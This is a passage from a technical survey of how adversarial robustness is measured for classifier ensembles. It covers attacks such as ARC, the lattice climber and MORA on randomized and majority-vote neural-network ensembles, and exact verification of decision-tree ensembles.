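The result doesn't hold under other draw probabilities either. If the ensemble draws member 1 at least half the time, the same sum never exceeds 50%. If it draws member 1 less often, fooling member 2 on every image leaves accuracy below 50%. A tester could have caught the error by attacking the members one at a time. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that when the ensemble drew member 1 at least 80% of the time, attacking member 1 alone was more effective than any version of adaptive PGD they tried.

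### ARC for neural networks

For a network, ARC estimates the distance and direction to each member's nearest class boundary by treating the member as linear around the current image. Suppose the member gives class c the highest logit. For every other class j, let hⱼ be the lead of c over j, and let wⱼ be the gradient of that lead. In the ℓ∞ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary with class j is

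ζⱼ = hⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₁

where ‖wⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. A lead of 1 with a gradient norm of 20 gives a distance of 0.05, whereas a lead of 3 with a gradient norm of 100 gives 0.03.

Each iteration of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from the current change δ, with a local step of zero.
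2. Take the members in decreasing order of draw probability. For each one, estimate the nearest boundary from the current image, including the local step so far.
3. Add the direction towards that boundary to the local step. The weighting rule is the one for linear members, with a step limit η in place of the budget ε. Rescale the result to length η.
4. Add this candidate step to δ, project the sum back into the budget, and run every member on the altered image. Keep the candidate if the expected accuracy is no higher than before.
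5. After the last member, add the local step to δ under the same condition.

The limit η keeps the attack within the region where the linear estimate is still reasonable. Dbouk and Shanbhag got their best ℓ∞ results with η = ε, which lets one local step use the whole perturbation budget.

The search over classes is slow when there are many of them, since each class needs its own gradient. Searching only the few classes with the highest logits after the top one makes it faster. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, searching four classes instead of all 99 alternatives cut the time for 10,000 test images from 50 minutes to under four minutes. The measured accuracy of a BAT ensemble rose only from 17.32% to 17.45%, though it rose to 18.59% when the search covered a single class.

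### The BAT re-test

ARC lowered the ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy from 61.10% to 40.71%. Member 1 alone scored 42.36% under ARC, so adding member 2 reduced accuracy by 1.65 points. Member 1 scored 45.66% under PGD, about five points above the ensemble's ARC result, but that comparison uses different attacks.

The pattern held across 16 combinations of network, dataset and norm, covering five architectures on CIFAR-10 and further tests on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Under adaptive PGD, the BAT ensemble scored 0.9 to 15.4 points higher than the single network. ARC lowered the ensemble's score by 4.3 to 20.4 points, always to below the single network's score under PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the draw probabilities, and accuracy under ARC was always highest when the ensemble used member 1 for every query.

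ARC can also overestimate robustness. In the ℓ∞ test on SVHN, it left the BAT ensemble with 52.01% accuracy. But when it attacked each member alone, it reduced member 1 to 49.01% and member 2 to zero, so attacking the two separately would have left the ensemble with at most 50%, whatever the draw probabilities.

BAT is an easy target because one member has no robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a randomized ensemble from three public ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, drawing each with probability 1/3. Each network kept an accuracy of about 87% on adversarial examples made against the others but failed completely on those made against itself. At 8/255, the ensemble scored 43.36% under adaptive PGD, about as much as an adversarially trained network, but only 14.88% under ARC. The low transfer between members weakened adaptive PGD, which averages over them, far more than it protected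 the ensemble.

ARC and adaptive PGD gave closer results when the ensemble's members were individually robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks from different random starting weights, each with a robust accuracy of about 62% in the ℓ2 norm. ARC was only slightly stronger than adaptive PGD on ensembles of these networks. Under both attacks, accuracy rose with the number of members, but an ensemble of all eight gained less than three percentage points over a single network.

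### Restarts, losses, logits and probabilities

Adaptive PGD became slightly weaker against the ResNet-20 BAT ensemble with a random start and restarts, although restarts normally strengthen an attack or leave it unchanged. The ensemble's accuracy under attack was 61.10% without a random start, 62.80% with one, and 62.95% with ten restarts. The attack weakened because it kept the restart with the highest average loss, which need not be the one with the lowest expected accuracy.

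An invented example with two classes shows how this happens. Suppose the ensemble draws member 1 with probability 0.9 and that two restarts end at changes A and B:

| Quantity | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's probability for the true class | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Member 2's probability for the true class | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Expected accuracy | 10% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.91 | 1.03 |
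| Average margin | −0.26 | −0.31 |
| Average probability for the true class | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Suppose an ensemble of two classifiers picks member 1 for nine queries in ten. One restart of an attack finds change A to the input, which fools member 1. Another finds change B, which fools only member 2, but so strongly that the average loss is higher than with A. An attack that keeps the restart with the highest loss will choose B, giving a measured accuracy of 90%. Keeping the restart with the lowest expected accuracy would choose A, and under that rule extra restarts can never raise the measured accuracy.

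The example also shows why it can matter whether the attacker averages logits or probabilities. Averaging the logits favours B, because member 2's very negative margin outweighs member 1's small positive one. Averaging the probabilities favours A, because a probability can't fall below zero, so the attacker gains almost nothing by pushing a fooled member further.

On the BAT ensemble, Dbouk and Shanbhag found little or no difference between averaging losses and averaging logits. Their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), compared averaging losses with averaging probabilities on nine ensembles of four or five adversarially trained members, drawn with equal probability. The abbreviation APGD-L means averaged logits in the 2022 paper and averaged losses in the 2023 paper. Averaging probabilities instead of losses changed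 the measured accuracy by less than half a point. ARC lowered it by another 0.45 to 2.61 points, and visiting the members in random order lowered it by a further 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Averaging probabilities seems to have mattered more for BAT. According to the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues independently broke BAT this way in 2022. It probably mattered more because BAT's member 2 is so easy to fool that its loss can dominate the average loss, as in change B. This should happen less often among members of similar robustness.

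### When a random draw beats a single network

The follow-up also gives an exact condition for two members to do better together than the better one does alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs that each member gets wrong under the best possible attack. Let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. Drawing at random helps if and only if

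P > |η₁ − η₂|

and the best choice is then to draw each member half the time. The error rate under attack is (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If both members have an error rate of 55% and P is 10%, the ensemble's error rate is 50%, a gain of five points.

BAT makes this condition very hard to meet. With the error rates that PGD measured on the ResNet-20 members, 54.34% and 100%, P would have to exceed 45.66%. This means that for at least 84% of the images where member 1 was vulnerable, no single change could fool both members. The theorem also implies that a 90/10 split between two members can never be better than every other split, although the search with adaptive PGD had repeatedly selected one.

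For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the error rate under attack is at least the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the error rate of the kth member when members are sorted from most to least robust. Five members that are each 42% accurate under attack could therefore reach 88% together, but only if no change to an input fooled two of them at once. Trained networks fall far short of this because changes that fool one member often fool others too.

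The follow-up's own training method, BARRE, is designed to increase P without giving up the robustness of any member. It starts from an adversarially trained network. Each new member starts with the previous one's weights and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, including itself. The members BARRE adds therefore keep much of their robustness, whereas BAT's member 2 has none.

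Randomized ensembles beat a single network when properly tested. Under the ARC attack on CIFAR-10, five ResNet-20 members trained with BARRE reached 47.35% accuracy with random ordering, compared with 41.99% for a single adversarially trained network. Five members trained independently reached 45.77%, so most of the gain did not depend on BARRE. Across three architectures and two datasets, BARRE gained 2.8 to 5.4 points over the single network, and independent training gained 2.0 to 3.8.

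Training with attacks that were stronger in testing did not produce more robust ensembles. Using ARC instead of adaptive PGD inside BARRE raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered it on the test images, so Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with adaptive PGD. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found a similar result in a separate experiment with ResNet-20 members and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Training with adaptive PGD gave a robust accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 49.6% for their lattice climber and 46.5% for ARC.

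### The lattice climber on trained networks

In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested the lattice climber on CIFAR-10 ensembles. Most came from the public DVERGE collection, which includes ensembles of three, five and eight networks trained with ADP, GAL, DVERGE or ordinary adversarial training. They also tested the five-member BARRE ensemble and ensembles trained with MRBoost, a method designed for ensembles that combine all their members' outputs.

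The other attacks had more computation available than the climber. With eight members, the climber used at most 1,800 gradient computations per image, ARC up to 6,400, and adaptive PGD up to 4,000 per start, with five restarts. The table gives selected results for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Training method and number of members | Adaptive PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
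| ADP, 3 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL, 3 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL, 8 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training, 3 | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 5 | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| BARRE, 5 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

The climber did best on every ensemble whose members had some form of adversarial training, beating ARC by at least 3.8 points and adaptive PGD by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Adaptive PGD was strongest against all the ADP ensembles and against the ensemble of eight GAL members, where it reduced accuracy to 3.9%, compared with 15.9% for the climber. The authors attribute this to these members being vulnerable to the same changes, which suits an averaged attack.

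With this much computation, adaptive PGD also beat ARC on most of the adversarially trained ensembles, although ARC had won on similar ensembles in the 2023 tests. How two attacks rank depends partly on their settings, which is another reason to run all three as a suite.

Giving adaptive PGD more iterations did not close its gap with the climber. On the five-member ensemble that combined DVERGE with adversarial training, raising the number of iterations from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy under adaptive PGD only from 42.0% to 41.9%. The climber, with random starts, five restarts and a shrinking step size, lowered accuracy on the same ensemble to 36.5%. An attack can therefore converge and still overestimate robust accuracy by more than five points.

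To test how much the order of the members matters to the climber, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tried all 120 possible orders on four of the five-member ensembles. Ten random orders gave results within 0.38 points of trying all 120, so ten are nearly enough for this attack. Both results could still be far from the true robust accuracy, because every order uses the same kind of gradient search.

Measured robust accuracy can fall sharply as attacks improve. The ensemble of three DVERGE members scored 43.36% under adaptive PGD in 2022, and one of the same kind scored 1.9% under the climber in 2025, even with a slightly smaller budget. The adversarially trained ensembles have lost much less, but their advantage over a single network is only a few points. None of these experiments gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could remove that advantage.

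Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomized ensembles often do no better than a single network. They note that five BARRE members score about the same (46.1%) as the single ResNet-20 in the 2022 paper (45.66%), but the two figures come from different attacks and budgets. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the BARRE ensemble loses about one point for every 0.001, so it would score roughly 44.7% under the climber at 8/255. The single network from the BARRE experiments scored 41.99% at that budget under ARC, so the ensemble would lead by 2.7 points instead of the original 5.4. Running the climber in five random orders lowers the ensemble's score by about one more point.

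## Experiments on majority-vote ensembles of neural networks

Each member that an attacker fools lowers the expected accuracy of a randomized ensemble. In contrast, a majority vote of nine members is still correct when four are fooled, so the attacker must find a single change to the input that fools at least five. With more than two classes, the true class may still win or tie unless the fooled members agree on the same wrong class.

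Two groups tested attacks on majority-vote ensembles using CIFAR-10 and reached opposite conclusions. In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues found that an ensemble was more robust when it combined its members by majority vote than when it summed their logits. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that voting was usually the least robust way to combine the members.

### Four attacks on a vote

The vote count has no useful gradient, so Devvrit and colleagues optimised a different objective and then tested the altered image on the majority vote. The simplest of their four attacks applies a standard white-box method to the summed logits. They say this was the only method previously used against majority votes.

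A greedier attack works on one member at a time:

1. Take the vote on the current image, and stop if it is wrong.
2. Among the members that still answer correctly, find the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
3. Take one small step that raises this member's loss, and project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat until the vote is wrong or the steps run out.

The attack takes no steps against members that are already wrong, but it can keep switching between the same members. Suppose one change can fool members 1 and 2 together, while member 3 shares no vulnerability with either. If member 3 starts with the lowest probability, the attack fools it first and then moves on to member 1. The steps against member 1 make member 3 correct again, and member 3 may again be the weakest, so the attack returns to it and might never try members 1 and 2 together.

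The attacker can also add up the members' losses. Devvrit and colleagues did this with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss, set so that a member's loss equals its margin while the member is right and zero once it is wrong. This makes it a multiclass version of the reverse hinge loss that the lattice climber uses, and members that are already fooled add nothing to the gradient. But the attack is still aimed at fooling all three members, when two would be enough. A third member that is hard to fool can steer the attack away from a change that would have fooled the other two.

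To avoid this, the fourth attack sums the losses over a bare majority of the members and tries every such majority in turn. With three members, there are three pairs to try. With five, there are ten groups of three, so each step takes 30 member passes instead of five. With 25, there are about 5.2 million groups of 13, which is too many to try.

### Why summed losses can be easier to optimise

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report an argument for summing losses instead of averaging probabilities. It comes from the team that finished third of 65 in the targeted-attack track of a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Write qₘ for the probability that member m gives to the attacker's target class. The loss on the averaged probabilities is −log((1/M) Σₘ qₘ), and the attacker tries to make it small. Jensen's inequality,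 applied to the logarithm, gives

−log( (1/M) Σₘ qₘ ) ≤ −(1/M) Σₘ log qₘ

The right-hand side is the average of the members' separate losses. An attacker who makes it small also makes the left-hand side small. The team preferred the right-hand side because the left-hand side couples all the members inside one logarithm.

Suppose that one member gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. If the attacker averages the members' probabilities, the gradient with respect to each member's target logit is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the member gives the target class. The first member's gradient is then about 90 times as large as the second's, so the attack keeps working mainly on a member that already predicts the target class. If the attacker sums the losses instead, the gradient is proportional to 1 − q, and the second member's is about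 ten times as large as the first's. In the team's experiments, summing the losses reached the target class more often at a given number of iterations.

The argument doesn't carry over to untargeted attacks, because raising an upper bound on a quantity doesn't necessarily raise the quantity itself. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to raise the loss on the true class. If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.000000001, 0.99 and 0.99, their average loss is about 6.9, yet both the vote and the averaged probabilities are right. If the attack instead lowered all three probabilities to 0.4, the average loss would be only 0.9, but with two classes every member would be wrong.

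An untargeted attack that sums the members' cross-entropies also suffers from saturation. If a member gives the true class a probability of 0.99999, the gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has a magnitude of only 0.00001, compared with 0.4 for a member at 0.6. This is a good reason to sum margins instead, using the C&W loss, because a margin changes at the same rate with the true class's logit however confident the member is.

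Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared several objectives for untargeted attacks on four networks that they had adversarially trained as one ensemble. With margins as the loss, attacking the members' mean loss worked best. Attacking a randomly chosen member at each step was slightly less effective, and attacking the maximum of the four losses was much less effective. However, their ensemble averaged the members' probabilities rather than taking a majority vote.

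### Tests on three adversarially trained networks

Devvrit and colleagues' main ensemble combined three networks. The first was trained on PGD examples in the standard way, the second with TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, and the third with MART, which gives special treatment to training images that the network gets wrong. Against the researchers' version of AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the networks' individual accuracies were 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86%, respectively.

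That version contained only AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks, one untargeted and one aimed at each of the nine wrong classes. The full suite was slow, and on a sample of 1,000 images the other two attacks had broken only one more image. The table shows the accuracy of the three-network vote under each attack.

| Attack | Summed logits | Weakest correct member |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 150 iterations | 63.18% | 63.29% |
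| FAB | 77.05% | 59.63% |
| Auto-PGD attacks | 65.22% | 57.32% |

FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. On the summed logits, it ends just past the sum's boundary, where two of the three members are often still right, which probably explains the 77.05%. The Auto-PGD attacks are normally stronger than plain PGD, but they also did worse than it on the summed logits. They raise the surrogate loss more efficiently, but a higher loss on the summed logits doesn't necessarily change the majority vote. When they attacked the weakest correct member instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

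Other attacks gave robust accuracies between these two results. Summing the C&W losses left 61.26% when the sum covered all three members and 60.59% when it covered only the most damaging pair. B&B, which follows a decision boundary to find smaller changes, left 58.68% when it attacked the weakest correct member. Devvrit and colleagues also ran RayS, which uses only the ensemble's final answers, on about 2,500 images and measured 62.57%. White-box Auto-PGD on the summed logits left 65.22%, and a white-box attack doing worse than one with so little information is one of the usual signs of gradient masking. A tester who stopped at the summed logits would have reported a gain of more than ten points over the best single network, whereas the stronger attack leaves a gain of about 2.5 points.

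The same experiments could have given an accuracy even lower than 57.32%. Devvrit and colleagues took that figure from a single attack instead of counting an image as broken if any of their attacks succeeded. Similarly, they reported the lowest accuracy that any single pair produced, but an attacker who tried all three pairs on each image would have done at least as well and probably better.

The tests also suggest that a vote can benefit from a weak member if it is different enough from the others. A vote of three TRADES networks with different starting weights scored 54.9% under the strongest attack. Replacing one of them with the PGD-trained network, which is about seven points less robust alone, raised the score to 56.03%. To measure how different two networks were, Devvrit and colleagues attacked each separately with PGD and computed the cosine of the angle between the resulting changes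 to the input, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.485 for two TRADES networks but only 0.2 for a TRADES network and a PGD-trained one. Two PGD-trained networks averaged 0.24, so the low figure for the mixed pair may be due as much to PGD training as to mixing the two training methods.

They then looked for the best three out of seven adversarially trained networks. Attacking all 35 combinations takes a lot of computation, so they devised a shortcut. They altered about 4,500 images, each by attacking one of the single networks, and ranked the combinations by how many altered images at least two of the three networks still classified correctly. This ranking agreed moderately with the measured robust accuracies (a rank correlation of about 0.5), and its top three included the best combination in each of three runs.

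That combination kept 59.84% accuracy under the Auto-PGD attacks on the weakest correct member. It contained the PGD-trained network, a TRADES network trained with small adversarial changes to its weights, and a network trained with hypersphere embedding. The TRADES network alone scored 57.6%, 2.2 points lower. Without it in the pool, the best vote scored 59.2%, compared with 54.86% for the best remaining single network.

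### The MORA attack

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, replaces the fixed sum over members with a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. Yu and colleagues designed it for all three deterministic aggregation rules. For a vote, it starts from the softened vote at a small temperature τ. A member's weight λ is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with that member's margin.

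To derive the weight, write s for a member's softmax outputs at temperature τ. Let "true" stand for the true class and "wrong" for the strongest wrong class, and assume that the ensemble has the same strongest wrong class as the member. The member then contributes (s_true − s_wrong)/M to the ensemble's softened margin. Now raise the logit of the wrong class slightly and hold the other logits fixed. The member's margin falls by the same amount as the logit rises. By the usual derivatives of the softmax,

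s_wrong rises at the rate s_wrong · (1 − s_wrong)/τ

s_true falls at the rate s_true · s_wrong/τ

The difference s_true − s_wrong therefore falls at the sum of these rates. Dividing by M gives the weight

λ = s_wrong · (1 + s_true − s_wrong)/(τM)

MORA sets λ to zero for a member that is already wrong. Raising the true class's logit instead would give s_true · (1 − s_true + s_wrong)/(τM). The two formulas agree when there are two classes but generally differ when there are more, because the margin alone then does not determine the softmax outputs.

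As an example, take two classes, one confident member with a margin of 2 and one wavering member with a margin of 0.1. The table gives λ multiplied by M:

| Temperature | Confident member | Wavering member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000004 | 3.93 | about 95 million |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.0495 | 0.0500 | 1.01 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the confident member gets almost no weight, and the attack concentrates on the correct member with the smallest margin. At a temperature of 10, the weights are almost equal, and the attack resembles the summed C&W loss, in which every member that is still correct counts equally.

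It is not entirely clear which of these MORA does. Yu and colleagues state in their main text that they used a temperature of 0.1 throughout, but their appendix gives 10 for voting because higher values helped the attack converge. Both statements could be true if 0.1 applies to the softened vote and 10 to the weights. In that case, the weights of the remaining members would differ little, so much of the benefit of reweighting probably comes from dropping the fooled members.

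The idea of dropping members had already appeared in the 2017 contest. Kurakin and colleagues report that the team behind the Jensen argument left out any member whose loss was already small enough, and that the runner-up in both attack tracks saw little benefit in continuing to attack undefended networks it had already fooled. Dropping fooled members suits a vote better than an average, because pushing them further gains no votes directly but can still help a little when probabilities are averaged. This difference may explain why Grefenstette and colleagues found that clipping the members' losses weakened their attacks.

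MORA combines the weighted members with the ensemble's own output in a single loss:

L = cross-entropy( β · norm(Σₘ λₘ zₘ) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E), y )

Here zₘ is member m's vector of logits and z_E is the ensemble's output, which for a vote is the softened vote. The number β balances the two terms, and the attack tries five values from 0 to 1. The function norm divides a vector by its margin, which the attack treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the margin is negative, norm returns zeros.

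After this division, the true class leads by exactly 1 in each term. With two classes, a lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.73, so the cross-entropy does not saturate no matter how confident the members are. The division also cancels the overall size of the weights, so only their ratios matter. But normalization alone did not always help. On a vote of eight DVERGE members, it raised the measured accuracy from 51.78% to 54.30%, and adding the weights then lowered it to 47.24%.

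MORA checks the ensemble's margin at every iteration and stops at the first success, whereas plain PGD keeps going and may end on an image that the ensemble classifies correctly. On a vote of eight GAL members, stopping at the first success alone lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. A shrinking step size lowered it by another 15.6 points and reweighting by 7.7, so only part of MORA's advantage over PGD comes from reweighting.

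### Votes, averages and sums compared

Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. They used a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, because almost all of these ensembles had near-zero robust accuracy at 0.03. They ran each ensemble under all three rules without retraining the members, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule. The table shows the results for ensembles of eight. The nominal test reproduces each training method's own evaluation, and the MORA columns use a version that adds targeted attacks on all nine wrong classes.

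| Training method | Vote, nominal test | Vote, PGD | Vote, AutoAttack | Vote, MORA | Averaged probabilities, MORA | Summed logits, MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 30.10% | 12.53% | 9.21% | 1.65% | 1.32% | 1.93% |
| GAL | 55.39% | 49.56% | 31.39% | 20.16% | 27.44% | 30.66% |
| DVERGE | 56.85% | 53.72% | 50.04% | 46.10% | 55.57% | 60.49% |
| TRS | 17.00% | 14.57% | 11.85% | 10.69% | 15.64% | 18.17% |

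Across all twelve cases, including the smaller ensembles, voting gave the lowest accuracy under MORA in nine. In the other three, accuracy was below 2% with every rule. Summed logits gave the highest accuracy in ten of the twelve cases.

Weaker attacks can reverse this order. In the nominal test, an ensemble of three ADP members had an accuracy of 41.62% with a vote, 29.12% with averaged probabilities and 3.44% with summed logits. Under MORA, accuracy was below 0.5% with all three rules. The gradient attack in the nominal test had revealed the members' weakness when their logits were summed, but not when they voted.

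AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was within one percentage point of MORA's on every ensemble that summed its members' logits, but up to 11.2 points too high on ensembles that voted. A better attack could therefore lower the published accuracy of a voting ensemble further than that of an ensemble that sums logits.

Voting scored low even though it requires the attacker to fool more members than the other methods do. With eight members, Yu and colleagues often needed to fool only two to change a decision based on summed logits and three to change one based on averaged probabilities, but at least four to change a vote. Four is enough because their algorithm counts a tie as a success. Ties are unlikely to explain why voting did worst, since it also did worst with three and five DVERGE or TRS members, where ties are rarer.

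A better explanation may be that a vote doesn't depend on how far the input is past each member's boundary. To break a vote, the attacker only has to push the input slightly over the boundaries of half the members. If the members' outputs are summed instead, the remaining members can outweigh the fooled ones if they are confident enough. This matters most for networks without adversarial training, which an attacker can easily fool one at a time.

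Grefenstette and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for their results but had not tested it. Their four-network ensemble, which averages probabilities, kept 49.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.9% for its best member alone. They suggested that members are more confident on the images where they resist attack, so averaging gives them more influence on those images. A majority vote would discard these differences in confidence.

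### Does voting help?

Differences in adversarial training and attack budget do not explain why the two studies disagree. Devvrit and colleagues used adversarially trained members and a budget of 0.03, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly used a budget of 0.01 and members without adversarial training. But Yu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at 0.03, and voting again did worst. With three members, robust accuracy was 38.24% for voting and about 42.6% for either of the other rules. With eight members, the figures were 34.03% and about 39.4%. Under PGD, the three-member vote had scored 55.35%, which was 17 points too high and would have made voting look like the best of the three rules.

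How the members differ seems to matter more. The members of each of Yu and colleagues' ensembles had the same architecture and kind of training, so their logits probably had similar scales. In Devvrit and colleagues' mixed ensemble, the weakest network's logits pulled the sum towards wrong classes. A vote ignores how confident each member is, so it limits the damage when the members that an attacker fools are the most confident, but it loses useful information when the most confident members are the ones that resist.

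Devvrit and colleagues' own results for similar members fit this explanation. Three TRADES networks had 56.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when their logits were summed, but 54.9% under the strongest attack when they voted. With three MART networks, the vote appears more robust than the sum, at 57.0% against 55.7%, but they did not run the Auto-PGD attacks on that vote. These attacks lowered the TRADES vote's accuracy by a further 2.2 points, and a similar drop would put the MART vote below the sum.

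They also compared voting with summing on five training methods whose single networks had robust accuracies within 0.7 points of one another. The best vote over three different methods had a robust accuracy of 59.17%, and the best sum had 57.9%. This is the strongest evidence that voting can help when no member is much weaker than the rest. But the lead is only 1.3 points, and the attack on the vote was less direct than the attack on the sum. The vote of the original mixed ensemble beats the sum over three TRADES networks by even less, 0.9 points.

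Yu and colleagues did not test MORA on an ensemble of PGD-trained, MART and TRADES networks, and no later work appears to have done so. On their majority vote of three adversarially trained DVERGE networks, MORA reduced accuracy under attack by 1.7 points more than AutoAttack did. A similar further drop on Devvrit and colleagues' vote would remove most of its 2.5-point gain over the best single network, but the vote would still be well above the 51.9% that the same three networks had with summed logits.

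Neither study tested a vote over members trained against attacks on the whole ensemble, though such training can matter a good deal. In Grefenstette and colleagues' experiments with averaged probabilities, two networks trained together this way had 52% accuracy after 500 PGD steps at 8/255, compared with 47% for two networks trained separately and 44% for a single network.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a clearly stronger attack on hard votes, but some of it bears on the disagreement. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* compared aggregation rules under transfer attacks in network intrusion detection. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities, and 52% against an ensemble that used another model to combine the members' outputs. Transfer attacks don't use the ensemble's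 gradient, so the vote could not benefit from hiding it. The result agrees with Yu and colleagues' ranking, though the data and the members were very different.

There is also some evidence that attacks work better when they replace a hard decision with a smooth approximation. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) tested a type of neural classifier in which the single best-matching category determines the answer. On all four image datasets, an attack on a smooth softmax version of this winner-take-all rule was stronger than one that optimised the rule directly.

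A majority vote has no gradient, yet testers still tend to leave out attacks that don't need one. *CEAR* (2026) compares two voting rules for ensembles of five networks, using mathematical guarantees as well as attacks. Its attacks, FAB and two forms of Auto-PGD, all need gradients. It omits Square, the only part of AutoAttack that uses just a model's outputs.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. Their method attacks all the models jointly, removes those it fools, and repeats the process on the rest. A majority vote is a stricter case, because the attacker must fool most of the models with a single altered input. They did not test voting, but one of their experiments suggests a risk for it. They trained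 20 varied digit classifiers further on labels from one shared teacher network. An attacker then needed noticeably fewer different inputs to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. Testing members one at a time would therefore miss that the pool had become easier to fool.

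## Exact computation on ensembles of decision trees

For an ensemble of decision trees, a tester can often compute exactly whether any allowed change to an input would fool the ensemble, and can check an attack's result against that answer. For a vote of neural networks, nobody knows how far the accuracy measured under the best attack is from the true robust accuracy. A decision tree compares one feature of the input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. In a random forest, many separately trained trees vote or average their outputs. Boosted trees are each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their numerical leaf values are added up, and the sign of the total gives the class. Neither kind of ensemble has a useful gradient, because an input usually reaches the same leaves after a small change.

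### Three small trees

An ensemble might have three trees with one split each, on three different features, that all vote for the true class. Suppose their thresholds lie 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 away from the input's feature values. An attacker who may change every feature by a little more than 0.05 can flip only one vote, which leaves the majority unchanged. A little more than 0.15 flips two votes and therefore the majority, so the smallest adversarial change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.15. For any number of one-split trees on separate features, a tester can find this size by sorting the distances and taking the one at which the majority flips.

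Now suppose the first two trees split the same feature in opposite directions. Tree 1 changes its vote if the feature falls by 0.05, and tree 2 changes its vote if the feature rises by 0.15. Each tree alone is as easy to fool as before, but no value of the feature fools both. The attacker therefore has to fool tree 3 and one of the first two, which raises the smallest adversarial change from 0.15 to 0.40.

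Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, use a similar pair of trees to show why testing each tree separately doesn't determine whether an attack can change the majority vote. The feature has the value 11, the thresholds are 10 and 12, and the attacker may move the feature by 2. Subtracting 2 makes one tree misclassify the input and adding 2 makes the other do so, but applying both changes leaves the input as it was.

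Conflicts like this one determine which combinations of leaves an input can reach in a large ensemble. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the number of combinations as 2 raised to the product of the tree depth and the number of trees. For 50 trees of depth 6, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations are contradictory, but a search is still needed to identify them.

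Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that no method can do this quickly for every ensemble unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. The sum is then positive only if every clause is true, so finding any input with a positive sum, at whatever distance, is as hard as 3-SAT. The construction also works for a majority vote. Each clause tree votes yes or no, and the ensemble gets extra trees that always vote no, one fewer than there are clauses, so yes wins only if every clause tree votes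 for it.

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hardness by requiring thresholds on the same feature in different trees to lie more than twice the attack budget apart. An attack can then move each feature across thresholds in at most one tree, so the smallest attacks on different trees change different features and combine without conflict, as in the first example. For each tree, the tester finds the box of inputs that reaches each leaf and measures the distance to the nearest box with a wrong answer. Sorting the trees by this distance gives the exact result for the vote. Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary forest and prune it until the threshold condition holds. They can verify the pruned forest in seconds, but it is somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies the approach to boosted trees.

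### The mixed-integer program

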